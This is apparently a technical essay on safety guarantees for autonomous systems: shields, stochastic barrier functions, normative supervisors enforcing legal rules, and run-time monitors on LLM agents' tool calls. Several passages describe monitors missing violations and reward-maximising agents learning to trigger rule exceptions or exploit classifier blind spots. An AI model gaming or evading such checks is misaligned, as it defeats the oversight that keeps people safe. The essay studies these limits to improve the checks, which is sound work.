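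Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that the designer has to assume a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model, because how early a fallback must begin depends on that limit. Without such a limit, they write, safety guarantees are impossible. The monitor would still detect departures when it takes measurements, but the fallback could only reduce the danger as far as possible.

Such a limit can be much weaker than the assumptions of an ordinary absolute shield. Suppose the operator assumes that the drone meets at most one two-cell gust before its fallback is complete. The shield then only has to block moves after which one such gust could push the drone into the zone. In column 3 the drone may fly west, and in column 2 it may fly anywhere except east. Under the absolute shield against repeated two-cell gusts, no cell on the map was safe. The results differ because the monitor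 detects the first gust and ends normal flight.

The fallback then has to keep the drone safe. A two-cell gust can leave the drone in column 4, where one ordinary gust would push it over the boundary. If it lands on the spot and the landing takes three steps, the chance of at least one gust is 14 per cent. Flying west is better, because an ordinary gust can then only return the drone to column 4. But the designer knows this only from a model of the wind that the monitor has just found to be wrong.

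Goodall's method also depends on a model. It learns from data how the system moves, but its guarantee assumes that the backup controller keeps the system inside its safe set under any disturbance. For the hopping robot, the researchers designed that controller from a simplified version of the simulator's own equations. On a real robot, they would have needed a model before learning began.

A small extension of the earlier bound shows how much a check can achieve. As before, let P(not C) be the probability that the model fails to cover the flight. If it fails, let m be the probability that the monitor misses the failure or reports it too late, and let r be the probability that the fallback fails after a timely warning. Then

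P(V) ≤ P(not C)·(m + (1 − m)·r).

With P(not C) at 1 per cent, m at 10 per cent and r at 5 per cent, the bound falls from 1 per cent to about 0.15 per cent. A perfect monitor would lower it only to 0.05 per cent, because the fallback would still fail in one case in twenty. Engineers can measure m and r by deliberately introducing known faults, but they can only guess at both numbers for faults that nobody has thought of.

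Defenders of checked conditions can fairly reply that an absolute shield without a monitor has all the same weaknesses and gives no warning. A shield with a probability budget can also be computed from a model that no longer fits. Adding a monitor to either shield removes some of the risk, provided that false alarms do not too often trigger a fallback that is itself dangerous, such as stopping a car on a motorway.

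### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose similar proofs for general AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be absolute or a bound on a probability. The world model plays the same role as a shield's environment model, so an error in it has the same consequences.

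Critics doubt that anyone could build an adequate world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that their value for the physical world depends on models and measurements that are mostly unavailable. The following-distance rule needs six numbers, but proving that a chatbot's answers will never help anyone make a poison would require a model that covers chemistry and predicts what people do with the answers.

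A run-time check would also be harder for advice. The water-tank monitor compares a prediction with a measurement every second, but the harm from a piece of advice may appear months later, when no fallback can undo it.

Supporters can reply that a world model need not be complete. It can overestimate what might happen, as the ship's shield did when it allowed for every position the other vessel could reach. Developers can also begin with narrow tasks in well-understood systems, such as controlling a power grid, and AI systems might do much of the work of writing models and proofs. This approach is plausible for engineering tasks, where small-scale proofs already exist. For general systems, overestimating what might happen has a serious drawback. In Goodall's experiment, the shield left the learned policy with no decisions to make, even though there were only eleven state variables.

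## Can a barrier function guarantee safety under random disturbances?

On a grid, a gust either moves the drone or doesn't, but real wind pushes on it continuously and with varying strength. Control theorists have given conflicting answers on whether a control barrier function can keep a system safe forever under such disturbances. The answer depends largely on whether the disturbance has a known maximum.

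### A steady push of known size

Let h be the drone's distance from the no-fly zone in metres, u the velocity that the controller commands (positive means away from the zone) and d the velocity that the wind adds. Then dh/dt = u + d. The filter's model leaves out the wind, so the filter permits any u down to −αh. Suppose that α is 1 per second, that the wind blows towards the zone at D = 0.2 metres per second, and that the agent approaches the zone as fast as the filter permits. Then

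dh/dt = −αh − D,

and h settles at −D/α, which is 20 cm inside the zone. A drone that starts 10 metres away crosses the boundary after about four seconds. It stops 20 cm further in, because there the filter commands an outward velocity of 0.2 metres per second, which cancels the wind. The breach is certain whenever the wind keeps blowing and the agent keeps pressing against the limit. Doubling α would halve the intrusion, but it would also let the drone approach twice as fast.

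Kolathaya and Ames (2018) developed a theory of such intrusions in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. A safe set is input-to-state safe if a bounded disturbance can push the system only into a slightly larger set, and the extra size shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. In the drone example, the larger set extends D/α into the zone. Engineers already added buffers to their limits but, according to Kolathaya and Ames, had no method for calculating how wide a buffer should be.

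A small disturbance can push the state far outside the safe set. In one example, the state x must not exceed 2 and follows dx/dt = −x + x²u. Without disturbances, u = 0 keeps x within the limit. But if a disturbance adds 1 to u when x is 2, x grows without bound in less than a second. A controller that applies u = −x² instead keeps x below 2.25 under the same disturbance. The designer therefore has to account for disturbances when choosing the controller.

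A law that draws a line around an airport treats 20 cm as a breach, so the operator has to add the margin outside the zone. The filter then requires

u ≥ −α(h − D/α) = −αh + D.

For any wind that never exceeds D, dh/dt is now at least −αh, so the drone never crosses the boundary. This restores the absolute guarantee, but the drone can no longer use 20 cm of airspace. If the wind blows at 0.3 metres per second, the drone settles 10 cm inside the zone. The operator has replaced the assumption that there is no wind with the assumption that the wind never exceeds D, and the proof cannot establish either assumption.

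Delay in reading a drone's position is another source of error besides wind. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, enforced a geofence on a real racing drone at more than 100 km/h, using a 10-gram microcontroller. At that speed a drone covers 20 cm in about 7 milliseconds, so even a delay that short would use up the whole margin.

### A theorem and its refutation

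Engineers often model disturbances as Brownian motion, a random path whose change over t seconds follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance proportional to t. A normal distribution has no maximum, so no safety margin covers every possible disturbance.

Clark (2020) extended barrier functions to this kind of noise in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*. His condition requires the expected rate of change of h to be at least −h whenever h is positive. According to his theorem, a controller that always meets this condition keeps the system safe for all time with probability one. This guarantee is nearly absolute, since unsafe paths may exist but have a total probability of zero. *Automatica* published the article in 2021, and several later papers relied on the theorem.

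*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) shows that the theorem is false. The counterexample is a point that moves by Brownian motion, without any control, and is safe as long as its position x is not negative. Let h = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is more than −h whenever h is positive, so the condition holds. But with probability 1, x eventually becomes negative, so the condition does not guarantee safety.

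Suppose that the point starts at distance 1 and that the variance grows by 1 per unit of time. The probability that it has crossed the boundary by time t is

2(1 − Φ(1/√t)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The factor of 2 comes from symmetry. Once a path has reached the boundary, it is equally likely to be on either side at time t, so a crossing is twice as likely as a final position on the wrong side. The formula gives 32 per cent by time 1, 75 per cent by time 10 and 92 per cent by time 100, and it approaches certainty as time goes on. The condition even allows an agent to steer towards the boundary at speed h. The probability of a crossing is then 58 per cent by time 1 and 99 per cent by time 5.

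Clark's proof splits time at the moments when h crosses a fixed level and establishes a lower bound on h for one interval after another. The proof works only if these intervals together cover all time. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often within any length of time, however short. The crossing times in the proof therefore all coincide, and the proof never establishes the bound beyond that moment.

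Nishimura and Hoshino had already noticed a contradiction in the literature in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (2022). A result in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) implied that such a system can leave the safe set in finite time with positive probability.

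### The cost of safety with probability one

The refutation also contains a corrected condition. Let μ be the expected rate of change of h and σ the strength of the noise in h. Then

μ ≥ σ²/h − h²·α₃(h)

guarantees safety with probability one, where α₃ is a strictly increasing function with α₃(0) = 0. Close to the boundary the last term vanishes and σ²/h grows without limit. If the noise spreads the drone's position by a standard deviation of 1 metre in the first second, the drone must fly outwards at about 10 metres per second when it is 10 cm from the zone, and at about 100 metres per second when it is 1 cm away. A drone with a top speed of 20 metres per second cannot meet the condition within 5 cm of the boundary.

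Over a short time t, noise moves the drone by roughly σ√t, while a speed of μ moves it by only μt. For very short times, √t is far larger than t, so when the drone is close enough to the boundary, noise moves it more than any fixed speed can.

Unlimited speed is not enough either, because the drone's speed away from the boundary must also grow fast enough as the drone approaches it. As So and colleagues prove, a speed of σ²/(2h) prevents the drone from ever reaching the boundary, but a speed proportional to 1/√h does not, even though it also grows without limit. The corrected condition requires about twice the necessary speed near the boundary, so it still works if the real noise is up to 41 per cent stronger than the model assumes.

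A drone with limited speed can make a crossing unlikely but not impossible. If it starts at distance m from the boundary and flies away forever at speed U, the probability that noise carries it to the boundary is e^(−2Um/σ²). At 5 metres per second from 1 metre away, with the same noise as before, this is about one in 22,000. Nishimura and Hoshino derive a bound of this form and present it as a probability of staying safe for all time, but their proof follows the system only until it first leaves a strip near the boundary. A delivery drone that returns to the boundary runs the risk again on each visit.

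Real controllers also work in steps. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) note in *Bounding Stochastic Safety* that the strong guarantees for continuous time generally assume a controller that can react infinitely fast. In their example, the controller picks a position at each step, noise with a standard deviation of 1 shifts it, and the system must stay within 1 unit of the centre. Even if the controller always picks the centre, which is the best choice, the system has a more than 30 per cent chance of failing at each step. After ten steps, the probability of at least one failure is about 98 per cent.

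The impossibility is a property of the environment model, as is the absolute guarantee for winds up to D. It doesn't prove that the wind will eventually push a real drone over the line, since a normal distribution gives a positive probability even to a gust faster than sound. The two sides can agree on the mathematics and still disagree about whether anyone can justify a maximum disturbance. Engineers can usually justify a maximum for a motor's thrust. Justifying one for errors in an estimated position is harder, and Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that standard estimation methods naturally lead to models with unbounded noise.

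### Guarantees for a limited time

If the noise has no maximum and the safe set is bounded, a controller that acts in discrete steps will eventually fail. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) explains that this happens because some disturbance will be large enough to force the system out of the safe set in a single step. The paper therefore bounds the probability of leaving the set within K steps, which gives a chance constraint with horizon K.

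Their method requires h to keep, on average, at least a fixed share a of its value from one step to the next. It then uses Ville's inequality, which a gambler can illustrate. Someone who enters a fair casino with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding £10. Here the gambler's fortune corresponds to the safety margin that the system has lost. If h can never exceed B and starts at h₀, a simple version of the bound is

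P(exit within K steps) ≤ 1 − a^K·h₀/B.

This formula does not include the strength of the noise, so the bound is the same in a breeze as in a storm. In *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, Cosner and colleagues replace Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which accounts for the variance and the largest shock in a single step. Suppose h starts at its maximum of 10 metres, a is 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and no step brings the drone more than 1 metre closer than expected. The two bounds are then as follows.

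| Standard deviation of the noise per step | Bound from Ville's inequality | Bound from Freedman's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 63% | 3% |
| 20 cm | 63% | 27% |
| 30 cm | 63% | 52% |

Freedman's inequality makes the bound much more useful when the noise is weak. But it assumes that no shock exceeds a fixed limit, here 1 metre, so part of the guarantee again depends on a limit that somebody has to justify.

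Barrier methods can give tight bounds. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, proves that if the true probability of leaving the safe set is strictly below a chosen threshold, some barrier function certifies this. For systems described by polynomials, a systematic search will eventually find one. The result assumes that the equations of motion and the noise are known exactly and that the noise acts in every direction. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) states that long horizons and high uncertainty "inevitably loosen finite-time certificates", but this concerns one particular formula. That formula has the advantage of covering a controller that has only noisy measurements of the state.

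*Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) still describes safety with probability one as the ideal, but then sets a permitted probability of failure over a fixed number of steps. *SafeMind* (2026), on four-legged robots, has a formula for the probability of staying safe for all time, but describes it as a target and not an unconditional guarantee. Wang and colleagues report that barrier functions designed for a probability of safety below one need much less control effort than those designed for probability one.

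### Probabilistic barrier functions and walking robots

Mestres and colleagues published a more direct method in October 2025. A probabilistic barrier function requires that, at every step, the system can choose an action that satisfies the ordinary barrier condition with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability of staying safe for H steps is then at least (1 − δ)^H. The designer can therefore choose δ to keep the risk over the whole run within a permitted total, whereas a shield that applies its threshold separately to each action provides no such limit.

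To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps to 1 per cent, the designer needs a δ of about one in 100,000. Mestres and colleagues give four ways to check the condition. One uses the mean of the disturbance, one uses the mean and variance, and two use recorded samples. One of the sample-based methods requires the chosen action to work for every recorded disturbance. With one control variable and 95 per cent confidence for the whole run, this method needs about 2.2 million samples, according to their formula.

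Mestres and colleagues first tested the methods in simulation, on a four-legged robot in a corridor 1 metre wide with random sideways pushes. With δ at 10 per cent and 20 steps, the theorem allows up to 88 per cent of runs to leave the corridor. In 400 runs per method, far fewer did. They attribute the gap partly to limited information about the noise and partly to combining a separate bound for each step instead of analysing the whole path. Under strong noise, the methods eventually reached a point where no action met the condition. The methods with the fewest violations generally reached that point first.

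The hardware test used a Unitree GO2, a commercial four-legged robot, on a course 3 metres long and 1 metre wide, with a sideways slope covered in slippery plates. External cameras tracked its position. The researchers recorded disturbances over 5,000 steps on the course and then compared three controllers. The robot consistently left the permitted strip with both the ordinary controller and a barrier-function filter that ignored disturbances. It stayed inside in four of five runs with the probabilistic filter.

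This is good evidence that accounting for the disturbance helps, but weak evidence of how accurate the guarantee is, because Mestres and colleagues do not report a predicted probability for these runs. One failure in five runs is also compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between 0.5 and 72 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The earlier evidence on how tight the guarantee is comes from simulation, including 5,000 trials of a two-legged robot in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*.

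A better hardware test would fix the predicted bound before the robot starts walking and then count violations over many runs. If the bound were 10 per cent, 29 runs without a violation would show with 95 per cent confidence that the true risk is lower. About 300 would show with the same confidence that the risk is below 1 per cent, which would make the bound at least ten times too high. The robot crosses the course in three seconds at the planned speed of 1 metre per second, so several hundred runs are practical. Confirming a bound of one in a million would take about three million runs without a violation.

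Researchers could also vary the length of the course to see whether the risk grows with the horizon as fast as the bound does. They could then change the surface after recording the disturbances to see whether the bound still holds.

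## Which legal rules can be checked at run time?

The walking robot had to stay inside a strip 1 metre wide, and cameras could measure whether it did. Many legal rules have no comparable measure of compliance. Any guarantee, absolute or probabilistic, is useful only if the enforcer can detect whether a rule applies and whether the system is following it.

### Measurement, recognition and judgement

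An enforcer can check some rules by comparing one number with a limit, such as a drone's maximum altitude or a €500 cap on a payment. Altimeters make errors, but engineers can measure these errors and add a margin. Speed limits are equally simple to check. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) note in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* that a system planning a car's path can discard every path on which the car would exceed the limit.

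Other rules require the enforcer to recognise an object or a situation. For example, a car must give way to pedestrians, and a company may not send personal data to outsiders. No instrument can measure whether something is a pedestrian or personal data, so the enforcer usually needs a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples. One of the German motorway rules that Huang and colleagues formalise prohibits driving faster than the traffic in the lane to the left, unless that traffic is congested, slow-moving or in a queue and the car goes only slightly faster. To follow this rule, the car has to recognise a queue as well as measure speeds.

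A third group of rules uses terms that require judgement, such as "safe speed" or "due care". Two competent people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a driver took due care. Engineers usually replace the judgement with a measurement. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, discusses a rule that permits a right turn at a red light if it is safe, and suggests "moving within 1 m of another object counts as unsafe" as one possible condition. An enforcer can check this condition, but it changes the rule. The new rule allows a car to speed past a cyclist with 1.1 metres to spare but forbids it to creep past a lamp post at 0.9 metres.

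Krasowski and Althoff's shielded ships broke none of the formal rules, but the two had left out the safe-speed rule. They considered it trivial because the ship's dynamics ensure a safe speed. That may be reasonable for a slow ship in clear weather, though the same top speed could be unsafe in fog.

### Uncertain labels

A typical proof about a self-driving car states that whenever the label "pedestrian" is present, the shield permits only actions after which the car can still stop in time. The proof treats "pedestrian" as a symbol and does not show that the camera and classifier will apply it to a person in a dark coat at night. If they fail to, the car does not brake, even though the shield works as proved.

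Many shields also convert the classifier's output into a yes or no. If the classifier estimates a 40 per cent probability of an obstacle and the cut-off is 50 per cent, the shield treats the road as clear. Probabilistic logic shields use the probability itself. Wen-Chi Yang, who co-developed them, works through an example in AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023).

A self-driving car faces a red light, with another vehicle to its right. Its sensors give a probability of 0.8 for an obstacle in front (the red light counts as one), 0.2 for one on the left and 0.5 for one on the right. The designer's rules assign a crash probability of 0.9 to accelerating towards an obstacle and 0.4 to turning towards one. Accelerating therefore carries a crash risk of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The shield multiplies the probability that the agent would choose each action by the probability that the action is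 safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Action | Chosen before | Probability of no crash | Chosen after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 100% | 17% |
| Accelerate | 50% | 28% | 24% |
| Brake | 10% | 100% | 17% |
| Turn left | 10% | 92% | 16% |
| Turn right | 20% | 80% | 27% |

The overall crash risk falls from 41 to 24 per cent. The adjustment varies smoothly with the evidence. If the sensors gave only a 40 per cent probability of an obstacle in front, the car would accelerate 41 per cent of the time. Yang reports that in tests on Atari games, agents with this shield were safer and earned more reward than agents with a yes-or-no shield or none.

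However, the method is a weak way to enforce a prohibition, because the car still accelerates towards a probable red light about one time in four. A designer could add a threshold, for example by blocking every action with a crash risk above 5 per cent, which would leave only braking and doing nothing. The calculation also assumes that the sensors' probabilities are correct, so if a classifier assigns a 2 per cent probability to an obstacle of a kind it has never encountered, the shield uses that figure.

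### A supervisor that handles exceptions

Even with perfect labels, the enforcer has to work out which rules apply. Shields usually express rules in temporal logic, which Neufeld considers ideal for simple safety constraints but less suitable for legal norms, partly because people can make mistakes when they translate interconnected exceptions by hand.

Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori built an alternative, the normative supervisor, which uses defeasible deontic logic. In this formal language for obligations and permissions, a stronger rule or an exception can defeat a conclusion. At the red light, one rule prohibits proceeding, and under another, turning right counts as proceeding. A permission to turn right when it is safe defeats the prohibition.

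They introduced the supervisor in 2021, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze and collects food while avoiding two ghosts. After it eats a special "power pellet", the ghosts become scared, and Pac-Man can eat them for extra points. The researchers added a rule that forbids eating ghosts. At each step, the supervisor works as follows:

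1. It receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the possible moves, and translates them into logical facts.
2. It adds rules about what counts as what in the current position. If a scared ghost could reach the cell to the north, for example, moving north counts as eating the ghost.
3. The facts, the rules and the priorities among the rules form a defeasible theory, which goes to a theorem prover. The prover derives a prohibition if a rule supports it and every opposing rule either does not apply or loses to a stronger one.
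4. The supervisor removes the prohibited moves, and Pac-Man's learned policy chooses the best of the rest.
5. If no move complies, the supervisor tests each one by assuming that it is obligatory. It counts the rules that then apply and subtracts the rules that the assumption defeats. It passes on the moves with the highest score and records the violation.

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) tested each version over 1,000 games. An agent trained only for points ate 1.74 ghosts per game without the supervisor and 0.043 with it, and won about 91 per cent of games either way. The prover took about a millisecond per move.

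Almost all the remaining violations occurred when scared ghosts approached Pac-Man from both sides. The supervisor examines only the next move, whereas a shield works backwards from forbidden states and is meant to keep Pac-Man out of such traps. Adding a rule against entering cells with power pellets eliminated the violations, but Pac-Man then won only 14 per cent of games. A stricter rule closed off the whole area around each pellet, which put some food out of reach, and Pac-Man lost every game.

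One violation happened even though the supervisor had read every fact correctly. In a version that protected only the blue ghost, Pac-Man and the blue ghost entered a power pellet's cell at the same time. The ghost was not scared when the supervisor checked the move. It became scared when Pac-Man ate the pellet, and Pac-Man then ate the ghost.

Neufeld says the supervisor needs no environment model, only a function that lists which statements are true in the current state. But the "counts as" rules contain a small environment model, because they assume that a ghost moves at most one cell per step. Outside a game, the list of true statements can also be wrong. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that in more complex applications the supervisor's accuracy depends on how accurately the agent perceives its surroundings.

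### Exceptions as incentives, and duties after a breach

An agent that maximises reward may try to trigger an exception to a rule. In another version of the game, Pac-Man was free to eat ghosts after its first violation. Over 1,000 games it committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the plain rule. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra reward taught Pac-Man to enter situations where a violation was unavoidable. The difference between 55 and 43 could easily be chance, but the mechanism is plausible. For instance, if a drone may enter a no-fly zone in an emergency, it could learn to let its battery run low nearby so that it can take a shortcut through the zone. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this "norm avoidance" and proposes ways to reduce it.

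Exceptions can also be lost when a legal rule is translated into a form that a program can check. Huang and colleagues dropped some exceptions to the left-lane rule because their data lacked the necessary road features, such as ramps. An enforcer that lacks an exception is stricter than the law and will block lawful driving.

Some duties, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, begin only after a violation. For example, a driver must not hit another car, but a driver who does must stop. The absolute shields described earlier treat a violation as a state the system never leaves, so they do not regulate what happens afterwards.

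Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, explain why a designer should not treat such duties as exceptions. In their example, a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. Treating the second rule as an exception would make white fences lawful, when they are only a less serious violation. The normative supervisor preserves this distinction. Neufeld and colleagues added the rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must be standing still. In a trap where every available action broke a rule, the supervisor recommended only standing still and recorded the violation.

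### Three ships and no lawful action

Suppose an autonomous ship is on a collision course with two others. COLREGS require it to hold its course and speed for the ship on its left and to give way to the ship on its right. It can fulfil either duty but not both. According to Krasowski and Althoff, COLREGS do not specify how to resolve such a conflict.

A shield that enforces both duties would have no action to permit in this situation. The backward computation would mark it as unsafe, along with every earlier situation from which the other two ships could create it. No shield can guarantee compliance from any of those situations, however accurate its environment model. Krasowski and Althoff limited their shield to two ships for this reason. They argue that regulators must resolve this conflict before autonomous ships can enter commercial service.

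The normative supervisor would still return an answer. Holding course and turning each fulfil one duty and violate the other. With one rule for each duty, the two actions get the same score, so the supervisor leaves the choice to the learned policy. If the policy is rewarded for arriving early, it will choose the action that gets the ship there sooner, whichever duty that violates.

Counting violated rules also ignores their importance. A car that swerves across a solid line without signalling violates two rules, while a car that hits a pedestrian may violate only one. Hatschka and colleagues instead give each obligation a level and a weight, and a violation at a higher level outweighs any number of violations at lower levels. Huang and colleagues similarly rank their three motorway rules, putting the safe following distance first, the no-overtaking sign second and the left-lane rule last.

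A ranking settles a conflict only if somebody has the authority to set it. Safety gives the motorway rules a fairly natural order. Both of the ship's duties are meant to prevent collisions, so safety in general does not favour either. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes a shield built from reasons for and against actions, which the agent could learn from a judge's feedback. The judge would still need a basis for deciding between the two ships.

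Another response is to train agents to follow the rules instead of filtering their actions. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, train agents to minimise penalties for violations, and show that this can handle exceptions, contrary-to-duty obligations and deadlines. The agent always has an action available, but nothing prevents it from choosing an unlawful one when a lawful one exists.

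### Software agents and tool calls

Agents built on large language models act through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, such as "transfer $100 to this account". An enforcer can inspect each request before a program carries it out. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a language for writing the rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement step. In the paper's example, a request to transfer money triggers the rule, the check asks whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement step asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or tell the language model to reconsider.

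The language handles every check the same way, but some checks are exact and others need a judgement from a classifier or a person.

| Rule | What the enforcer can check exactly | What something else must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers above €500 need approval | The amount in the request | Whether several small transfers are really one payment |
| Pay only family members without asking | Whether the account number is on a list | Whether the list is right |
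| Send no personal data outside the company | The recipient's address | Whether the text contains personal data |
| Run no destructive commands | Whether a listed command appears in the code | What the code will actually do |

A rule can check a script's text exactly and still fail to detect what the script does. For example, a rule that searches for the delete command "rm" misses a script that deletes the same file in another way. Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide correctly for every script whether running it will delete a file. Engineers can often avoid this problem by moving the check to the operating system, which receives an explicit request for each deletion.

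Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79 per cent. The researchers found that the programs in two categories did not contain the flaw the instructions had asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91 per cent, in line with the article's claim of over 90 per cent. Most of the remaining unflagged programs were in the side-channel vulnerability category, where the rules flagged only 3 of 25.

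The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. These included all 24 flagged for "unsafe deserialization", which means rebuilding program objects from stored data that may contain hidden code. In the case they describe, the script itself contained the data, so the general warning did not apply.

These figures do not measure how often the rules would misfire in everyday work. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the test covered, and the test contained no ordinary instructions. False alarms matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of a company's e-mails contain personal data, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 e-mails, it catches 95, misses 5 and wrongly flags 495. About five out of six alerts are false, and employees may soon approve them without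 reading them.

A second test, with a simulated household robot, did include safe tasks. The rules prevented every hazardous task, such as pouring water on a laptop, and the share of safe tasks completed fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. The pouring rule uses a list of things the robot is allowed to pour water on, such as houseplants. To apply it, a real robot would also have to recognise the object in front of it, such as the laptop.

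Writing rules by hand takes effort, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. These rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, whereas hand-written rules succeeded in all eight. For the household robot, Wang and colleagues report that the generated rules caught 71 per cent of hazards and that 96 per cent of their alerts were correct. But a table in the same article gives 96 per cent as the share of hazards stopped, so it is unclear how many hazards the rules missed.

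### Predicting a violation

A check on the next action can come too late. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. After nine minutes away, it has broken no rule, but it may be too far from the kitchen to return in time. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, estimates the probability of a future violation.

An expert chooses true-or-false statements that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on". Each combination of true and false values is a state. The system counts the transitions between states in recorded runs. If the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 recorded steps from a certain state, the estimated probability of that transition is about 17 per cent. While the agent works, the monitor uses these estimates to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability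 falls below a chosen threshold.

The system also gives a small probability to transitions that never occurred in the recordings, which makes the model less likely to miss one. It does this only for transitions the expert considers possible, so the model can still lack one that the expert overlooked. Unlike a shield's environment model, the learned model describes the agent and its surroundings together, so a new version of the language model that behaves differently may make the estimates out of date even if the kitchen has not changed.

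In driving simulations, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds. Typical warnings may be much shorter. For household agents, telling the language model to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent and kept task completion at 80 per cent of its original level. Stopping the agent, the strictest setting, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent, which still left about one unsafe outcome in sixteen, and it lowered task completion further.

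Checks on tool calls also assume that the agent can act only through the calls the enforcer inspects. In 2026, several evaluation environments that developers had assumed were isolated turned out not to be.

### Measuring how often a check misreads a rule

Developers could test a check on a random sample of situations from ordinary operation. Lawyers or other experts would decide, without seeing the enforcer's output, whether the rule applied and whether the system followed it. Comparing their judgments with the enforcer's output would give separate rates for missed violations and false alarms. As with the walking robot, developers would need about 300 violations, all caught, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the check misses fewer than 1 per cent.

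Running the test twice would show where the errors come from. In the first run, people supply the correct labels by hand, so any remaining errors come from the translation of the law into formal rules. In the second run, the classifier supplies the labels, and it causes any additional errors. Krasowski and Althoff's earlier work is a starting point for the first run because they applied their formal collision rules to recordings of real ships. When a human captain's actions violate a formula, an expert can decide whether the captain or the formula was wrong.

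For rules that call for judgement, several experts should assess each case independently. If they disagree about due care in 20 per cent of cases, no check can match all of them in those cases. The developers should report this disagreement alongside the error rate.

The developers should also repeat the test with an agent trained to maximise reward while the check is active, because that agent may learn to choose the streets where the classifier misses the most pedestrians.

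## When is a hard limit the better encoding of a legal rule?

An enforcer that recognises every situation correctly can still let a drone break the rule if the enforcer's environment model mispredicts what happens next. An operator with a probability budget also breaks the rule sometimes, but has accepted a certain number of breaches in advance. The choice between a hard limit and a budget depends largely on whether an unforeseen breach is as bad as an accepted one.

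### One rule enforced three ways

Suppose the law forbids delivery drones from entering a no-fly zone, and an operator has 10,000 deliveries to make. The short route passes close to the zone. It saves 5 minutes per trip but carries a 1 per cent risk of entry, which the environment model represents correctly. The long route has no risk in the model, but the model is missing a transition, and the true risk is 0.1 per cent.

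The operator can encode the prohibition in three ways:

- A hard limit permits only routes that have no risk in the model, so every drone takes the long route.
- A budget permits an average risk of 0.5 per cent per trip. An agent that wants to save time uses all of it by taking the short route on half of the trips.
- A penalty lowers the agent's reward for each entry. If it is worth less than 500 minutes, a 1 per cent risk costs the agent less than the 5 minutes it saves, so every drone takes the short route.

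The table gives the expected results. A breach counts as planned if the model predicted the risk and the operator accepted it to save time.

| Encoding | Minutes saved | Planned breaches | All breaches, long route at 0.1% | All breaches, long route at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 0 | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Budget of 0.5% | 25,000 | 50 | 55 | 150 |
| Penalty below 500 minutes | 50,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

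The last column shows what happens if the model is badly wrong and the long route is really the more dangerous one. The order of the three encodings then reverses. Let r be the true risk of the long route and x the share of trips on the short route. The expected number of breaches per trip is

0.01x + r(1 − x) = r + x(0.01 − r).

Each trip on the short route raises the expected number of breaches if r is below 1 per cent and lowers it if r is above 1 per cent. The budget always falls between the two extremes.

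The operator doesn't know r, but can use its expected value. Suppose r is either 0.1 or 2 per cent. The hard limit still gives fewer expected breaches unless the operator puts the chance of the higher figure above 47 per cent, so ordinary doubt about a model doesn't justify replacing a hard limit with a budget. The budget relies on the same faulty model for half of its trips, and it adds 50 breaches that the model predicted.

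### Is a planned breach worse?

An airport has to stop landings whenever a drone enters the zone, whatever the operator's model predicted. If stopped landings are the only harm being considered, all breaches should count equally.

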